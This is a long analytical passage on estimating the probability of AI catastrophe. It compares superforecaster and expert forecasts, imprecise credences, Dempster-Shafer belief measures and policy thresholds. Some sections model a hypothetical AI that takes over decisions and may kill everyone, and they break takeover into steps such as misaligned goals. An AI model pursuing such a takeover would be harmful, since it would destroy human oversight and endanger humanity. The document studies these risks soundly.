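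In the same report, superforecasters expect advanced AI slightly sooner than experts do. In 2022, they gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom would say AGI exists by 2030, while specialists gave 9%. In 2026, both groups gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, so each group's forecast implies only a 40% chance by its median date (50% of 80%). The definition of AGI was demanding, since the AI had to outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost.

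A month later came questions about catastrophe. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert estimated the chance that AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years:

| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In 2022 the tournament's AI specialists had put the probability of the same event by 2100 at 12%, without assuming rapid progress. Expert estimates can differ noticeably depending on whom an organiser recruits, and the panel's experts are different people, so the difference doesn't mean that opinion has become calmer. Superforecasters were more worried than the experts about smaller disasters. They gave a 70% chance that AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050, while experts gave 62%.

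To combine the two rows, a reader needs the probability of rapid progress, and the panel's best-known figure for it is misleading. In 2025 the institute reported that the average expert gave rapid progress a 23% chance. But the question had asked what percentage of panellists would choose "rapid" as the best description of progress by the end of 2030. Someone certain that 23% would choose it would enter 23%, while giving no chance to a majority choosing it.

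### Records, subject knowledge and weights

It is reasonable to consult superforecasters about AI catastrophe. Whether AI destroys humanity depends partly on how governments react and how conflicts end, and superforecasters have predicted such things well. They have also seen how often confident predictions fail. But their reputation rests partly on a comparison in which questions were open for an average of 214 days, and accuracy over months is weak evidence that their forecasts for 2100 will be accurate.

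Small probabilities are even harder to check against outcomes. If 100 independent risks each had a 3% chance of happening, the specialists' figure, there would be a 95% chance that at least one happened. At the superforecasters' 0.38%, that chance would be only 32%. Telling the two figures apart would therefore take about 100 comparable cases, and there is only one. Waiting won't help much either, because humanity's survival to the end of 2030 would favour the superforecasters' forecast for that date over the specialists' by a factor of only 1.0002.

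Specialists' track record justifies giving their forecasts extra weight on how fast AI improves, but they have no comparable record on whether very capable AI would kill people or whether societies would stop it. A reader could therefore trust the specialists on whether AGI will arrive and the superforecasters on what would follow. Because the superforecasters put extinction by 2100 at about 1% if AGI arrives by 2070, this approach gives an overall estimate of at most about 1%. A reader who thinks technical knowledge is needed to recognize the danger would choose a higher number. Either choice is easier to defend than weighting the two groups equally on the whole question merely because there are two of them.

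### A midpoint that belongs to one side

The adversarial collaboration shows what splitting the difference does when opinion has a gap in the middle. At the end, no sceptic was above 2% and no concerned participant below 2.4%. The same forecasts can be combined in several ways:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Mean of all 22 forecasts | 12.1% |
| Midpoint of the two medians | 10.1% |
| Median of all 22 forecasts | 2.2% |
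| Geometric mean of the odds of the two medians | 1.7% |

The midpoint of 10.1% is about five times the estimate of the most worried sceptic but well within the concerned group's range. The geometric mean falls inside the sceptics' range and below everyone in the concerned group. The median of 2.2% falls in the gap between the two ranges. None of these is a figure that both groups had already come close to.

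The institute also chose the equal numbers, recruiting eleven people from each side to study their disagreement, not to represent informed opinion. If it had recruited twice as many sceptics as concerned participants, with each group's average unchanged, the overall mean would have been 8.2%.

A credence near 10% can still be right for an outsider who thinks the two sides' general pictures of AI are equally likely to be correct, and who puts the risk at 0.12% under one and 20% under the other. But the outsider needs a reason to consider them equally likely, and the track records don't provide one.

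The same reasoning applies to the sceptics. If the concerned group's picture implies a 20% risk, someone whose overall estimate is 0.12% can give that picture at most a 0.6% chance of being correct. Giving it even a 5% chance would raise their estimate to at least 1%. Being so sure that well-informed opponents are wrong requires strong evidence, and the superforecasters' record on AI, including the 2.3% chance they gave to a gold-medal performance by 2025, doesn't justify such confidence. Sceptics therefore have reason to raise their estimates, though to well below 10%.

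## Ranges and measures of ignorance in place of one probability

The mean of the 22 forecasts in the adversarial collaboration was 12.1%, but that number doesn't show how much evidence lies behind it. Some philosophers and statisticians think a single probability can't show this, and would replace it with a range or report a separate measure of ignorance.

### The boxer, the wrestler and the coin

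*The Boxer, the Wrestler, and the Coin Flip* (Gelman, 2006) compares the toss of a fair coin with a fight between the world's greatest boxer and the world's greatest wrestler. We give heads a probability of 50% because of what we know about coins. Someone with no idea how the fight would go might also give the boxer 50%, but that figure comes from the principle of indifference.

A defender of single probabilities can reply that new evidence would move the credence in the boxer much more than the credence in heads. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) points out that this doesn't explain why many people would rather bet on the coin. If both credences are exactly 50%, the two bets have the same expected value.

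Daniel Ellsberg described a similar preference in 1961. An urn holds 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, which implies that they think red is more probable. But they would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue", which implies that they think blue is more probable. No single set of probabilities fits both choices, though both make sense to someone who prefers known odds.

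People might instead make these choices because they suspect that whoever offers the bet has fixed the urn. Some experiments have also found the pattern less often than economists usually assume. So people's bets are weak evidence that ignorance needs its own kind of credence, and the better arguments concern what the evidence supports.

### Imprecise credences

An imprecise credence is a belief state represented by a set of probabilities instead of a single one. People often picture it as a committee whose members each hold one complete and coherent set of opinions that the evidence allows. In Ellsberg's urn, every member gives red a probability of 1/3. Their probabilities for blue range from 0 to 2/3, as do their probabilities for yellow, and each member's probabilities for the two colors add up to 2/3. The two ranges alone don't show that the probabilities must add up this way, so the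 full belief state is the set of all the members' probabilities.

Suppose a betting ticket pays £100 if it rains tomorrow. A person with a credence of 45% in rain would buy it for less than £45 and sell it for more. A person with an imprecise credence of 10% to 80% would clearly buy it below £10 and sell it above £80, but at prices in between, the evidence doesn't favour buying or selling.

Uncertainty that no single probability can express is often called Knightian, after the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished it from measurable risk in 1921. In the extreme case, the range of probabilities runs from 0 to 1.

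The great advantage of that extreme range is that it doesn't depend on the partition. In the cube factory, an even spread over lengths conflicts with an even spread over areas. But someone who allows every possible distribution over lengths also allows every possible distribution over areas and volumes, so they don't have to choose between the three.

The drawback of a range from 0% to 100% is that evidence can't change it. Bayes' rule updates each probability in the range, but the updated probabilities still run from 0% to 100%. Ten independent pieces of evidence, each twice as probable if AI catastrophe is coming as if it isn't, would move a range of 1% to 90% to between 91% and 99.99%, but would leave a range of 0% to 100% unchanged. Philosophers call this belief inertia. To learn from evidence, a person has to exclude some probabilities from the start, and needs a reason for excluding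 those and not others. A range therefore reduces the problem of choosing a prior without removing it.

### DiGiovanni's case against always having a best guess

The researcher Anthony DiGiovanni argues that people needn't always have a best guess. When asked whether one thing is more likely than another, less likely or equally likely, they can reasonably answer "none of these".

DiGiovanni considers, as one example, whether pausing AI development would reduce the risk to humanity's survival. Suppose a person's credence that it would is 45% to 65%, partly because nearly 34,000 people have signed an open letter calling for a pause. The number of signatures then rises to 40,000. If the person's credence had been exactly 50%, this small increase should move it above 50%. But 6,000 more signatures would hardly settle the question for someone who couldn't begin to weigh the arguments for and against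 a pause. Similarly, in the example of the bridge and the novelist, a little more traffic left the comparison as unclear as before.

People usually reply that anyone can produce a number if pressed. DiGiovanni accepts this, but thinks the number a person gives under pressure needn't be what they believe. Averaging the range doesn't help either, because it requires weights that the person has no basis for choosing. Equal weights bring back partition dependence. Suppose catastrophe requires two steps, and the probability of each is somewhere between 20% and 80%. Multiplying the two midpoints gives 25%. Working out the range for both steps together first gives 4% to 64%, which has a midpoint of 34%.

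Forecasters' records are a better argument for precision, because people who give exact probabilities for political events do considerably better than chance. Had they given only wide ranges, they would have left out some of what they knew. DiGiovanni replies that this success is evidence about questions that resolve within a few years, and that it is very uncertain how far it extends to unprecedented events. That seems right for AI catastrophe by 2100, but it is less convincing for nearer questions, such as how quickly AI will improve at writing software, where forecasters have outcomes to learn from.

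The ends of a range can be as arbitrary as a single number, since it may be hard to justify 45% to 65% over 42% to 66%. DiGiovanni grants that the boundaries are vague but says that a range is still less arbitrary than a point. However, the argument doesn't determine how wide the range should be. Two people could accept all of it and still disagree greatly about AI catastrophe, with one holding a credence of 4% to 6% and the other 1% to 90%.

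### White's coin puzzle

Imprecise credences can change in strange ways when new information arrives. In Gelman's example, suppose a friend who saw both events reports only that either the coin landed heads and the boxer won, or it landed tails and the wrestler won. Let x be the credence that the boxer wins. Before the report, the first combination had a probability of x/2 and the second (1 − x)/2. These add up to 1/2, so the credence in heads after the report is (x/2) ÷ (1/2) = x.

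Someone who gave the boxer 50% still gives heads 50%, but someone whose credence in the boxer ran from 0 to 1 now has a credence in heads that runs from 0 to 1 as well, even though the coin is fair and the report seems to contain no news about it. In *The boxer, the wrestler, and the coin flip, again* (Gelman 2011), a reader asks why the coin has to take on the fight's range merely because the two outcomes match. The whole range carries over because each committee member's credence in heads becomes that member's earlier credence in the boxer.

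Roger White, who defended the principle of indifference with an argument from symmetry, used a puzzle with the same structure against imprecise credences. White takes a statement you know nothing about and finds out whether it is true. He writes the statement on one side of a fair coin and its denial on the other, with the true one on the heads side. He paints over the coin so you can't tell which side is heads, then tosses it, and you see the statement come up. With imprecise credences, your credence in heads goes from 50% to the whole range from 0 to 1.

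This widening, called dilation, would also have happened if the denial had come up, so you know before looking that your credence in heads will spread to cover the whole range from 0 to 1. A widely accepted rule, the Reflection Principle, requires people's present credences to match the ones they expect to have later, so it seems that your credence should never have been 50%. Topey argues in *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle* that defenders of imprecise credences must either find a compelling reason to reject this rule or accept that the rational credences in White's case are precise.

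The defenders' best point is that what you see on the coin is relevant. If the statement comes up, anyone sure that it is true should conclude that the coin landed heads, and anyone sure that it is false should conclude tails. Seeing the statement leaves heads at 50% only for someone whose credence in it was exactly 50%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the belief states after the two possible results are different sets, although both give heads a range from 0 to 1. The committee members most confident of the statement become the most confident of heads if the statement comes up, and the least confident if its denial does.

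So dilation is less irrational than it looks, but it shows that the width of a range does not measure how little evidence someone has. The person in White's puzzle has gained information and lost none, yet their range for heads has become as wide as possible.

### Whether bets reveal a single number

Another difficulty is how a person with an imprecise credence should act. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, imagines two bets on rain, offered one straight after the other:

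- Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't.
- Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't.

Taking both bets guarantees a gain of $5. A person with a single credence in rain will want A if that credence is below 60% and B if it is above 40%, so they will always take at least one. But if their credence runs from 10% to 80%, some committee members favour each bet and others oppose it. Most decision rules that philosophers have proposed would then allow the person to refuse both, which leaves them $5 worse off than taking both, whether or not it rains.

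A person could avoid this by betting as if their credence were the midpoint of their range, 45%. Elga objects that a ticket paying $100 if it rains would then be worth exactly $45 to them. Evidence too vague to support a credence of exactly 45% also seems too vague to support a price of exactly $45.

Bradley and Steele reply in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (2014) that people with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of decisions. Elga has acknowledged that one kind of decision rule rules out refusing both bets, though it leads to counterintuitive choices elsewhere. There is still no agreed decision rule. Bradley, who defends imprecise credences, describes the resulting conclusions about decisions as "largely negative", because choosing under severe uncertainty is bound to be hard.

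That would not show that the beliefs are mistaken. Someone who can't rank two careers could make a badly planned series of choices between them and end up worse off than in either one. Few people would conclude from this that everyone secretly has an exact ranking of careers.

Some economists hold that a person's choices show what they believe, so anyone who has to accept or refuse a bet at every price reveals a probability at the price where they switch. But a small change in price can distinguish someone who judges buying and declining equally good from someone who can't judge between them. If a person thinks a ticket that pays £100 if an event happens is worth exactly £40, knocking a penny off the price should persuade them to buy it. A person whose credence in the event ranges from 10% to 80% may be as undecided at £39 or £50 as at £40. If forced to name a price, they might say £40, but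 that number could depend on mood, habit or a wish to get the question over with.

### Belief, Plausibility and a half-seen die

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published in May 2026, Lohn (2026) suggests that experts report their ignorance by giving two numbers besides a probability. Belief is the strength of the evidence for a statement, and plausibility is one minus the strength of the evidence against it.

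Lohn gives the example of a six-sided die when you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, so the Belief that a star will come up is 1/6. At most four sides have a star, so the Plausibility is 4/6, and the gap between the two values comes from the three unseen sides.

For AI, the brief expresses this as a triplet, [C, N, I], in which C is certainty that catastrophe will occur, N is certainty that it won't, and I is ignorance. The three add up to 1. Belief is C, and Plausibility is C + I, which equals 1 − N. The die's triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6].

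The idea comes from a theory that Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s. Its appeal is clearest with witness testimony. If a witness who is 80% reliable accuses Colonel Mustard, the theory assigns 80% Belief to Mustard's guilt. The other 20% isn't evidence of his innocence, because an unreliable witness can still happen to be right.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix*, every Belief of this kind is the lower end of some set of probabilities. An imprecise credence of 1/6 to 4/6 could therefore describe the die. Lohn warns that this reading can fail once people combine conflicting evidence. The theory differs from imprecise probability in how it combines evidence.

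### Combining experts at 15% and 20%

Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% confident of catastrophe. Before combining their estimates, an analyst has to decide what the remaining 85% and 80% mean.

If the 0.85 and 0.8 are ignorance, the triplets are [0.15, 0, 0.85] and [0.2, 0, 0.8]. Neither expert has any evidence against catastrophe, so the combined ignorance is 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68, Belief is the remaining 0.32, and Plausibility is 1.

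If the remainders instead represent certainty that there will be no catastrophe, the triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]. The experts' agreement on catastrophe is 0.15 × 0.2, or 0.03, and their agreement on its absence is 0.85 × 0.8, or 0.68. The other 0.29 is conflict. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and scales up the rest, which gives a Belief of 0.03 ÷ 0.71, or 0.042. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, so Belief stays at 0.03 and Plausibility rises to 0.32.

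The brief also considers an analyst who thinks each expert only 30% reliable, and so multiplies C and N by 0.3 and treats the rest as ignorance:

| What the experts' remaining 85% and 80% mean | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either | 0.32 | 1 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster's | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Yager's | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe, from experts who are 30% reliable | Dempster's | 0.078 | 0.58 |
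| Certainty of no catastrophe, from experts who are 30% reliable | Yager's | 0.076 | 0.59 |

The same two percentages can therefore produce Beliefs that differ by a factor of ten. Most of that difference comes from what the experts meant by the remainder, which only they know. This supports Lohn's main recommendation, that anyone who asks for a probability should also ask how strong the evidence is for catastrophe and how strong it is against.

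The combined numbers are more suspect, because when every expert assigns the remainder to ignorance, each new expert can only raise the Belief. Ten experts at 15%, treated as independent, would give 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or 80%. If all ten had read the same reports, a figure near 80% would be unjustified. Lohn recommends geometric pooling for experts who have the same evidence, which would keep the combined figure at 15%.

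When the experts assign no weight to ignorance, Dempster's rule is the same calculation as multiplying their odds from an even prior. It therefore has the same fault of treating any estimate below 50% as evidence against catastrophe.

The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh showed that discarding conflict can also produce absurd results. In his example, one doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis, another is 99% sure that it is concussion, and each gives 1% to a brain tumour. The tumour is the only diagnosis both consider possible, so Dempster's rule gives it a Belief of 1. Yager's rule gives it a Belief of 0.0001 and assigns the rest to ignorance, which describes their disagreement much better. Lohn acknowledges that the choice of rule can lead to "strange and varied outcomes" and calls this an important shortcoming.

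Gelman's example is a problem for this theory too. It combines a fair coin and complete ignorance about the fight with the friend's report that either the coin landed heads and the boxer won, or it landed tails and the wrestler won. These pieces of evidence don't conflict, so both rules give the same result. The probability of heads stays at 50%, which is an improvement on dilation. But the boxer's Belief and Plausibility both become exactly 50%, which means complete ignorance about the fight has become a precise probability because of a coin that had no influence on it.

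### Where indifference returns

In the adversarial collaboration, the sceptics' initial median was 0.1% and the concerned group's was 25%, a 250-fold difference. Lohn shows that both groups could still have had the same Belief in catastrophe. The sceptics' triplet might be [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned group's [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. They would then agree about the evidence for catastrophe and disagree only about the evidence against it.

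Lohn presents this as a mathematical possibility but adds that the groups' stated reasons suggest otherwise. The concerned participants cited species that died out when a more intelligent one arrived. This is evidence for catastrophe, so their C was probably higher than the sceptics'.

The example also depends on how the brief turns a triplet into a probability, which is to divide C by C + N. This ignores the size of I. The triplet [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], from someone who knows almost nothing, becomes 0.25, and so does [0.25, 0.75, 0], from someone with no ignorance at all. Another obvious method would be to split the ignorance equally between catastrophe and no catastrophe:

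| Triplet | C ÷ (C + N) | Ignorance split equally |
|---|---|---|
| Half-seen die: [1/6, 2/6, 3/6] | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Sceptics: [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] | 0.001 | 0.25 |
| Concerned group: [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Nearly total ignorance: [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| No ignorance: [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With the ignorance split equally, the 250-fold gap between the groups shrinks to a factor of two, although neither group's triplet has changed.

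Splitting the ignorance equally applies the principle of indifference. According to a footnote in the brief, the other method relies on it too, because ignorance is "effectively a uniform prior (i.e., 0.5)". The formula uses the ratio of C to N as a likelihood ratio and applies it to even prior odds. With a prior of 1% instead, the triplet [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] would give a probability of 0.3%. With no evidence either way, the formula gives 0 ÷ 0, which is how Boole represented complete ignorance. Belief and Plausibility can therefore describe ignorance without assuming indifference, but converting them into a single probability requires a prior.

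The brief also misdescribes external Bayesianity, one of the properties it uses to recommend geometric pooling. It takes the term to mean that the order in which experts are combined doesn't matter. The standard meaning is that the result is the same whether experts' estimates are pooled before or after updating on shared evidence. Lohn says in a footnote that averaging fails the test when two experts each combine with a third before combining with each other. But averaging 10%, 20% and 60% in pairs gives 37.5% whether the first two experts start by combining with each other or with the third. Order does matter for geometric pooling in pairs with equal weights, which gives 33% if the expert at 60% joins last and 21% if the expert at 10% does. The mistake doesn't affect the brief's calculations, but it removes one stated reason for preferring geometric pooling to averaging.

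### What a range keeps

An average of 45.5% could come from two experts who both say 45.5% or from one at 1% and another at 90%. A range of 1% to 90% shows the disagreement. It also avoids the problem simple averages had with the Hugging Face hack, because the set of both experts' updated estimates is the same whether someone collects their opinions before or after the news.

Averaging can also contradict something all the experts agree on. Suppose two experts each think that a pair of safeguards would fail independently. One gives each safeguard a 1/3 chance of failing, and the other gives each 2/3. Their probabilities that both fail are 1/9 and 4/9, which average 28%. But each safeguard's average chance of failing is 1/2, so if the failures were independent, the chance of both would be 25%. The averaged opinion therefore treats the failures as linked, which both experts deny. The link makes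 sense for a listener who doesn't know which expert is right, since one failure would be evidence for the more pessimistic expert. But it misrepresents what the experts think, while keeping their two opinions as a set preserves their agreement that the failures are independent.

Ranges also lose information. Nine experts at 0.1% and one at 50% give the same range as one at 0.1% and nine at 50%. One person with an extreme view can also widen a range almost as far as they like, but has a limited effect on an average. By the end of the adversarial collaboration, the forecasts ran from 0.0001% to 55%, and a reader who saw only those two numbers couldn't tell that half the participants were at 2% or below. Publishing all 22 forecasts would avoid both problems.

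## What decisions an uncertain estimate can support

Someone whose credence ranges from 1% to 90% doesn't always have to narrow the range before acting. Suppose a £2,000 flood barrier would save a house from £100,000 of damage. The barrier is worth buying if the chance of a flood is above 2%, because 2% of £100,000 is £2,000. A homeowner who is unsure whether the chance is 10% or 50% should buy it either way, while one who is unsure whether it is 1% or 10% has a reason to find out more. Choosing between estimates changes the decision only when they fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

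### The risk a planner would accept for faster growth

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) calculates such a threshold for building AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people. In its model, a planner acting for all of humanity chooses between two futures. In one, people stay in charge, there is no risk of extinction, and consumption grows by 1.75% a year. In the other, AI takes over the main decisions. With probability p it kills everyone at once, and otherwise it serves human interests perfectly and consumption grows by 30% a year.

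The planner discounts the future by 3% a year, gives extinction a value of zero, and values consumption of C (in multiples of the subsistence level) at

u(C) = (C¹⁻ᶿ − 1) ÷ (1 − θ)

θ sets how quickly extra consumption loses its value. At θ = 1 the formula becomes the logarithm of C, so every doubling of consumption adds the same value. When θ is above 1, the value has an upper limit. If W₀ is the total value of the future without a takeover and W₁ is the total value with well-behaved AI, the gamble is worth taking when (1 − p)W₁ is more than W₀, which is the same as p being less than 1 − W₀/W₁.

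| θ | Largest acceptable risk | If the risk is 1% | If it is 10% | If it is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | anything short of certainty | build | build | build |
| 1 | 45% | build | build | don't build |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | don't build | don't build | don't build |
| 2 | 0.001% | don't build | don't build | don't build |

Growiec and Prettner consider θ = 1.5 realistic, which makes an acceptable risk of 0.28% their main result. In this table, whether the estimated risk is 1%, 10% or 50% affects the decision only at θ = 1. Raising θ from 1 to 1.5 cuts the acceptable risk by a factor of about 160, and θ describes attitudes to wealth and risk, not AI.

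The 0.28% limit is also less secure than it looks, because it depends on how much people are assumed to consume already. At θ = 1.5, the value of consumption can never exceed 2. The published thresholds fit a world in which people already consume about 47,000 times the subsistence level, which is worth 1.99. Unlimited wealth could add only half a per cent to that value, so it would justify almost no risk. If people now consume 50 times the subsistence level, which is more plausible, the same formula gives a limit of 8.8%, so the planner would build at a risk of 1% and refuse at 10%.

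The planner also cannot choose to wait. If a ten-year delay would remove the risk entirely, waiting is better under the formulas with the original starting level when the risk is above 0.09% at θ = 1.5, or above 12% at θ = 1.

Growiec and Prettner decline to estimate the risk, but they illustrate how people might reach various figures. One illustration, labeled "Radically Agnostic", assigns 50% to each of four steps: such AI arrives, it takes over, its goals are wrong from the start, and, if they start out right, it fails to correct them when they later go wrong. The risk is then 0.5 × 0.5 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5), or about 19%. Someone who reached 19% this way, purely out of ignorance, should refuse to build the AI at θ = 1.5 but go ahead at θ = 1.

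### Decisions that hold across the range

Some decisions are the same at almost any published estimate. Growiec and Prettner also calculate the share of consumption humanity should give up every year to remove the risk. At θ = 1, it is 87.5% for a 10% chance of immediate extinction. The same formula gives 19% for a risk of 1%, and over 99.9% for a risk of 50%. Even a risk of 0.01% would justify giving up 0.2%, or about $39 billion a year in the United States alone. By one estimate they cite, the world spent about $50 million on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020.

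These sums assume that the money would remove the risk completely, which nobody knows how to do at any price, so they can't serve as budgets. But they make it hard to defend spending as little as the world did in 2020, whether the risk is 0.01% or 50%.

The case for a particular project depends on how far it would lower the risk. Gowers, who is unsure how high the risk is, reasons that if mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. The number is the same whether the probability falls from 50% to 49.9% or from 1% to 0.9%. The starting estimate matters only because it limits how large the reduction can be. Someone who puts the risk at 0.01%, for example, can't believe that anything will lower it by 0.1 percentage points.

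A single p(doom) can mislead policy decisions because it usually assumes that some precautions will be taken. One reader made this point in a comment on *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, by Narayanan and Kapoor. If astronomers found a large asteroid heading for Earth and we were sure we could divert it, the chance of extinction would be close to zero, but that would be no reason to cancel the mission. Likewise, someone who puts AI catastrophe at 1% because they expect governments to regulate AI can't use the 1% as an argument against regulation. They need to estimate the risk both with and without regulation.

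The case for expensive measures, such as a long pause in AI development, depends on the estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that suit a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. One reader asked whether the policies should also do good if the risk is high, which is a fair objection. Their rule excludes any measure that is useful only if the risk is real, just as a homeowner who bought only things that are useful without a flood would never buy a flood barrier.

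### Whether the estimates are good enough for policy

Narayanan and Kapoor have a more basic reason for keeping these probabilities out of policy. They see three ways a forecaster might persuade a sceptic, and think none of them works for extinction caused by AI.

An inductive estimate relies on a base rate. People have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as comparisons for AI. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

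A deductive estimate comes from a trusted model of how the world works. For asteroids, scientists can estimate how often large impacts happen from thousands of small ones, and use data from nuclear tests to work out how large an impact would darken the sky and ruin harvests. There is no comparable theory for AI. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level AI needs by comparing it with the brain, but that doesn't help predict whether people would keep control.

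A forecaster who gives a subjective estimate relies on judgement and cites a good track record to support it. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no track record could show whether someone exaggerates small risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other never goes below 1%. If they forecast different sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, it would take around 100 million forecasts to be 95% sure that the one who always reports the true probability gets the better score under a common scoring rule, and around a trillion under the Brier score. If they answer the same questions, their scores differ only on events with true probabilities below 1%, so about 100,000 questions would be enough under the first rule. That is still far more than anyone will answer.

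People don't have to justify an estimate they use only for their own decisions. But a government that bans the open release of AI models burdens people who disagree, and Narayanan and Kapoor hold that it owes them reasons they can examine. In their view, a liberal state shouldn't limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so it is up to those who want restrictions to justify their estimates.

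This last step is the strongest part of their case. A person can reasonably act on a hunch, but an expert's hunch of 10% is a poor reason to give someone whose business a new law will close. It is less clear why the lack of a justified number should favour leaving AI alone. Narayanan and Kapoor also write that restrictions are likely to increase the risk, which is itself a judgement about how likely catastrophe is under different policies.

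### Doing nothing and the Challenger launch

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Price (2023) replies to people who dismiss the risk of AI catastrophe as speculative. The essay's main principle is that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it.

Price's main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven crew members. Cold weather had caused seals in the booster rockets to fail. The day before, engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the seals, had argued for hours that it would be too cold to launch safely. A NASA manager asked, "When do you want me to launch – next April?" Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers. NASA's management said it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100.

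NASA had no large trials from which to calculate the risk, but it still had to launch or wait, and launching made sense only if the danger was small. Price argues that rough probabilities drawn from experts' judgement are unavoidable whenever "doing nothing" is just one of the options. The same holds for AI, since a government that leaves developers alone is treating the risk as low enough to accept. It can do so without an exact figure in mind, and an official with an imprecise credence may not have one, but leaving developers alone is hard to defend if the risk is 50%.

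The Challenger comparison is a good reply to anyone who wants measured frequencies before taking precautions. It is a weaker reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's demand for reasons, because the engineers had reasons that others could examine, based on how the seals worked and what cold could do to them. Price accepts that expertise was unusually clear-cut in that case. Waiting for a warmer day would also have done little harm, whereas a long delay to advanced AI could mean losing large benefits if the technology turned out to be safe and useful.

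Price suggests using commercial aviation as a guide to acceptable risk. With about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, the risk is roughly 1 in 10 million per flight, which he calls a very crude upper limit for AI that threatens the whole species. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% for extinction by 2100 is 38,000 times as high. If Price's limit is right, estimates of 1%, 10% and 50% would all warrant action. But his limit is based only on the harm, while Growiec and Prettner's limit of 0.28% also accounts for the benefits of AI.

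A threshold this low is open to the objection that anyone could stop any project by claiming it might have a terrible enough outcome. Price replies that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. This reply works only if those people have grounds for their estimates.

### Whether 1% is a modest starting point

People often defend a figure such as 1% as the lowest estimate a humble person could give. The philosopher David Thorstad criticises this kind of argument in *Epistemics (Part 10)*, a December 2025 post on Reflective Altruism. He mainly targets the "time of perils" hypothesis rather than p(doom). This hypothesis holds that the risk of human extinction is high now but will soon fall and stay very low. He makes the same complaint about claims that AI poses a large near-term risk that people can do something about.

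The hypothesis affects how much humanity gains by surviving this century. If the risk stayed at 20% a century, humanity would last about five centuries on average. If it fell 10,000-fold after this century, survivors could expect about 50,000 more centuries. Someone with only a 1% credence in such a fall should still expect a future of hundreds of centuries. Another philosopher, Richard Yetter Chappell, had similarly argued that even a 1% chance of extremely high stakes makes the stakes high in expectation.

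Thorstad objects that anyone can invent claims with high stakes, such as that a dictator will torture everyone for a very long time, or that everyone will have to listen to Christmas carols for ever. Such claims mostly exclude one another, so most of them must have tiny probabilities. Out of a million incompatible claims, at most 100 can have a probability of 1% or more. Thorstad concludes that a strong claim about the future starts with a trivial probability and needs substantial argument to justify a larger one. He adds that a case that relies on five separate 1% chances has a probability of one in 10 billion.

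Chappell replied in the comments that Thorstad had misread him. He said the 1% was meant to illustrate how expected value works, and his point was that a hypothesis can't be dismissed just because it is probably false. He also rejected the idea that low probabilities are the default. He wrote that reasonable people disagree about which claims are implausible to begin with, that neither side's priors count as justified by default, and that whoever wants to change the other's mind has to supply an argument.

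Thorstad's arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't determine which claims are improbable. As another commenter, David Mathers, pointed out, endless carols are one very specific future, while the risk of extinction could fall in many ways. People also have a lasting reason to want that risk to fall, and hardly any reason to want endless carols. "AI catastrophe" is similarly broad, so the number of possible futures doesn't show that its probability is tiny. Nor does it show that the probability is at least 1%, and Thorstad is right that "you can't rule it out" is no argument for that figure. Chappell is right that neither a tiny probability nor 1% is neutral.

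Many decisions about AI don't depend on this dispute. Gowers's figure of eight million lives counts only people alive today, so his calculation requires no assumption about the next 50,000 centuries.

### Percentages in public

Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% prompted a simpler complaint, which reached a wide audience in the autumn of 2026. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (2026), Jake Gold, an engineer who builds AI infrastructure, objects that a stated probability implies expertise and evidence. He contrasts Hubinger with the epidemiologists who advised on Covid, who could study populations and compare earlier outbreaks. Gold thinks people in AI should warn the public by explaining how things could go wrong, without giving a number.

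Harford points out that people make predictions as small talk, to attract attention or to build a reputation, as well as to make better decisions. He doubts that swapping p(doom) figures is a good way to start a serious conversation about regulating AI. He retells a story about a mainframe maker whose planners carefully forecast world demand for computing power. The forecast might have been perfectly accurate and still of little use, because the company needed to know whether people would do their computing on mainframes or on laptops and games consoles.

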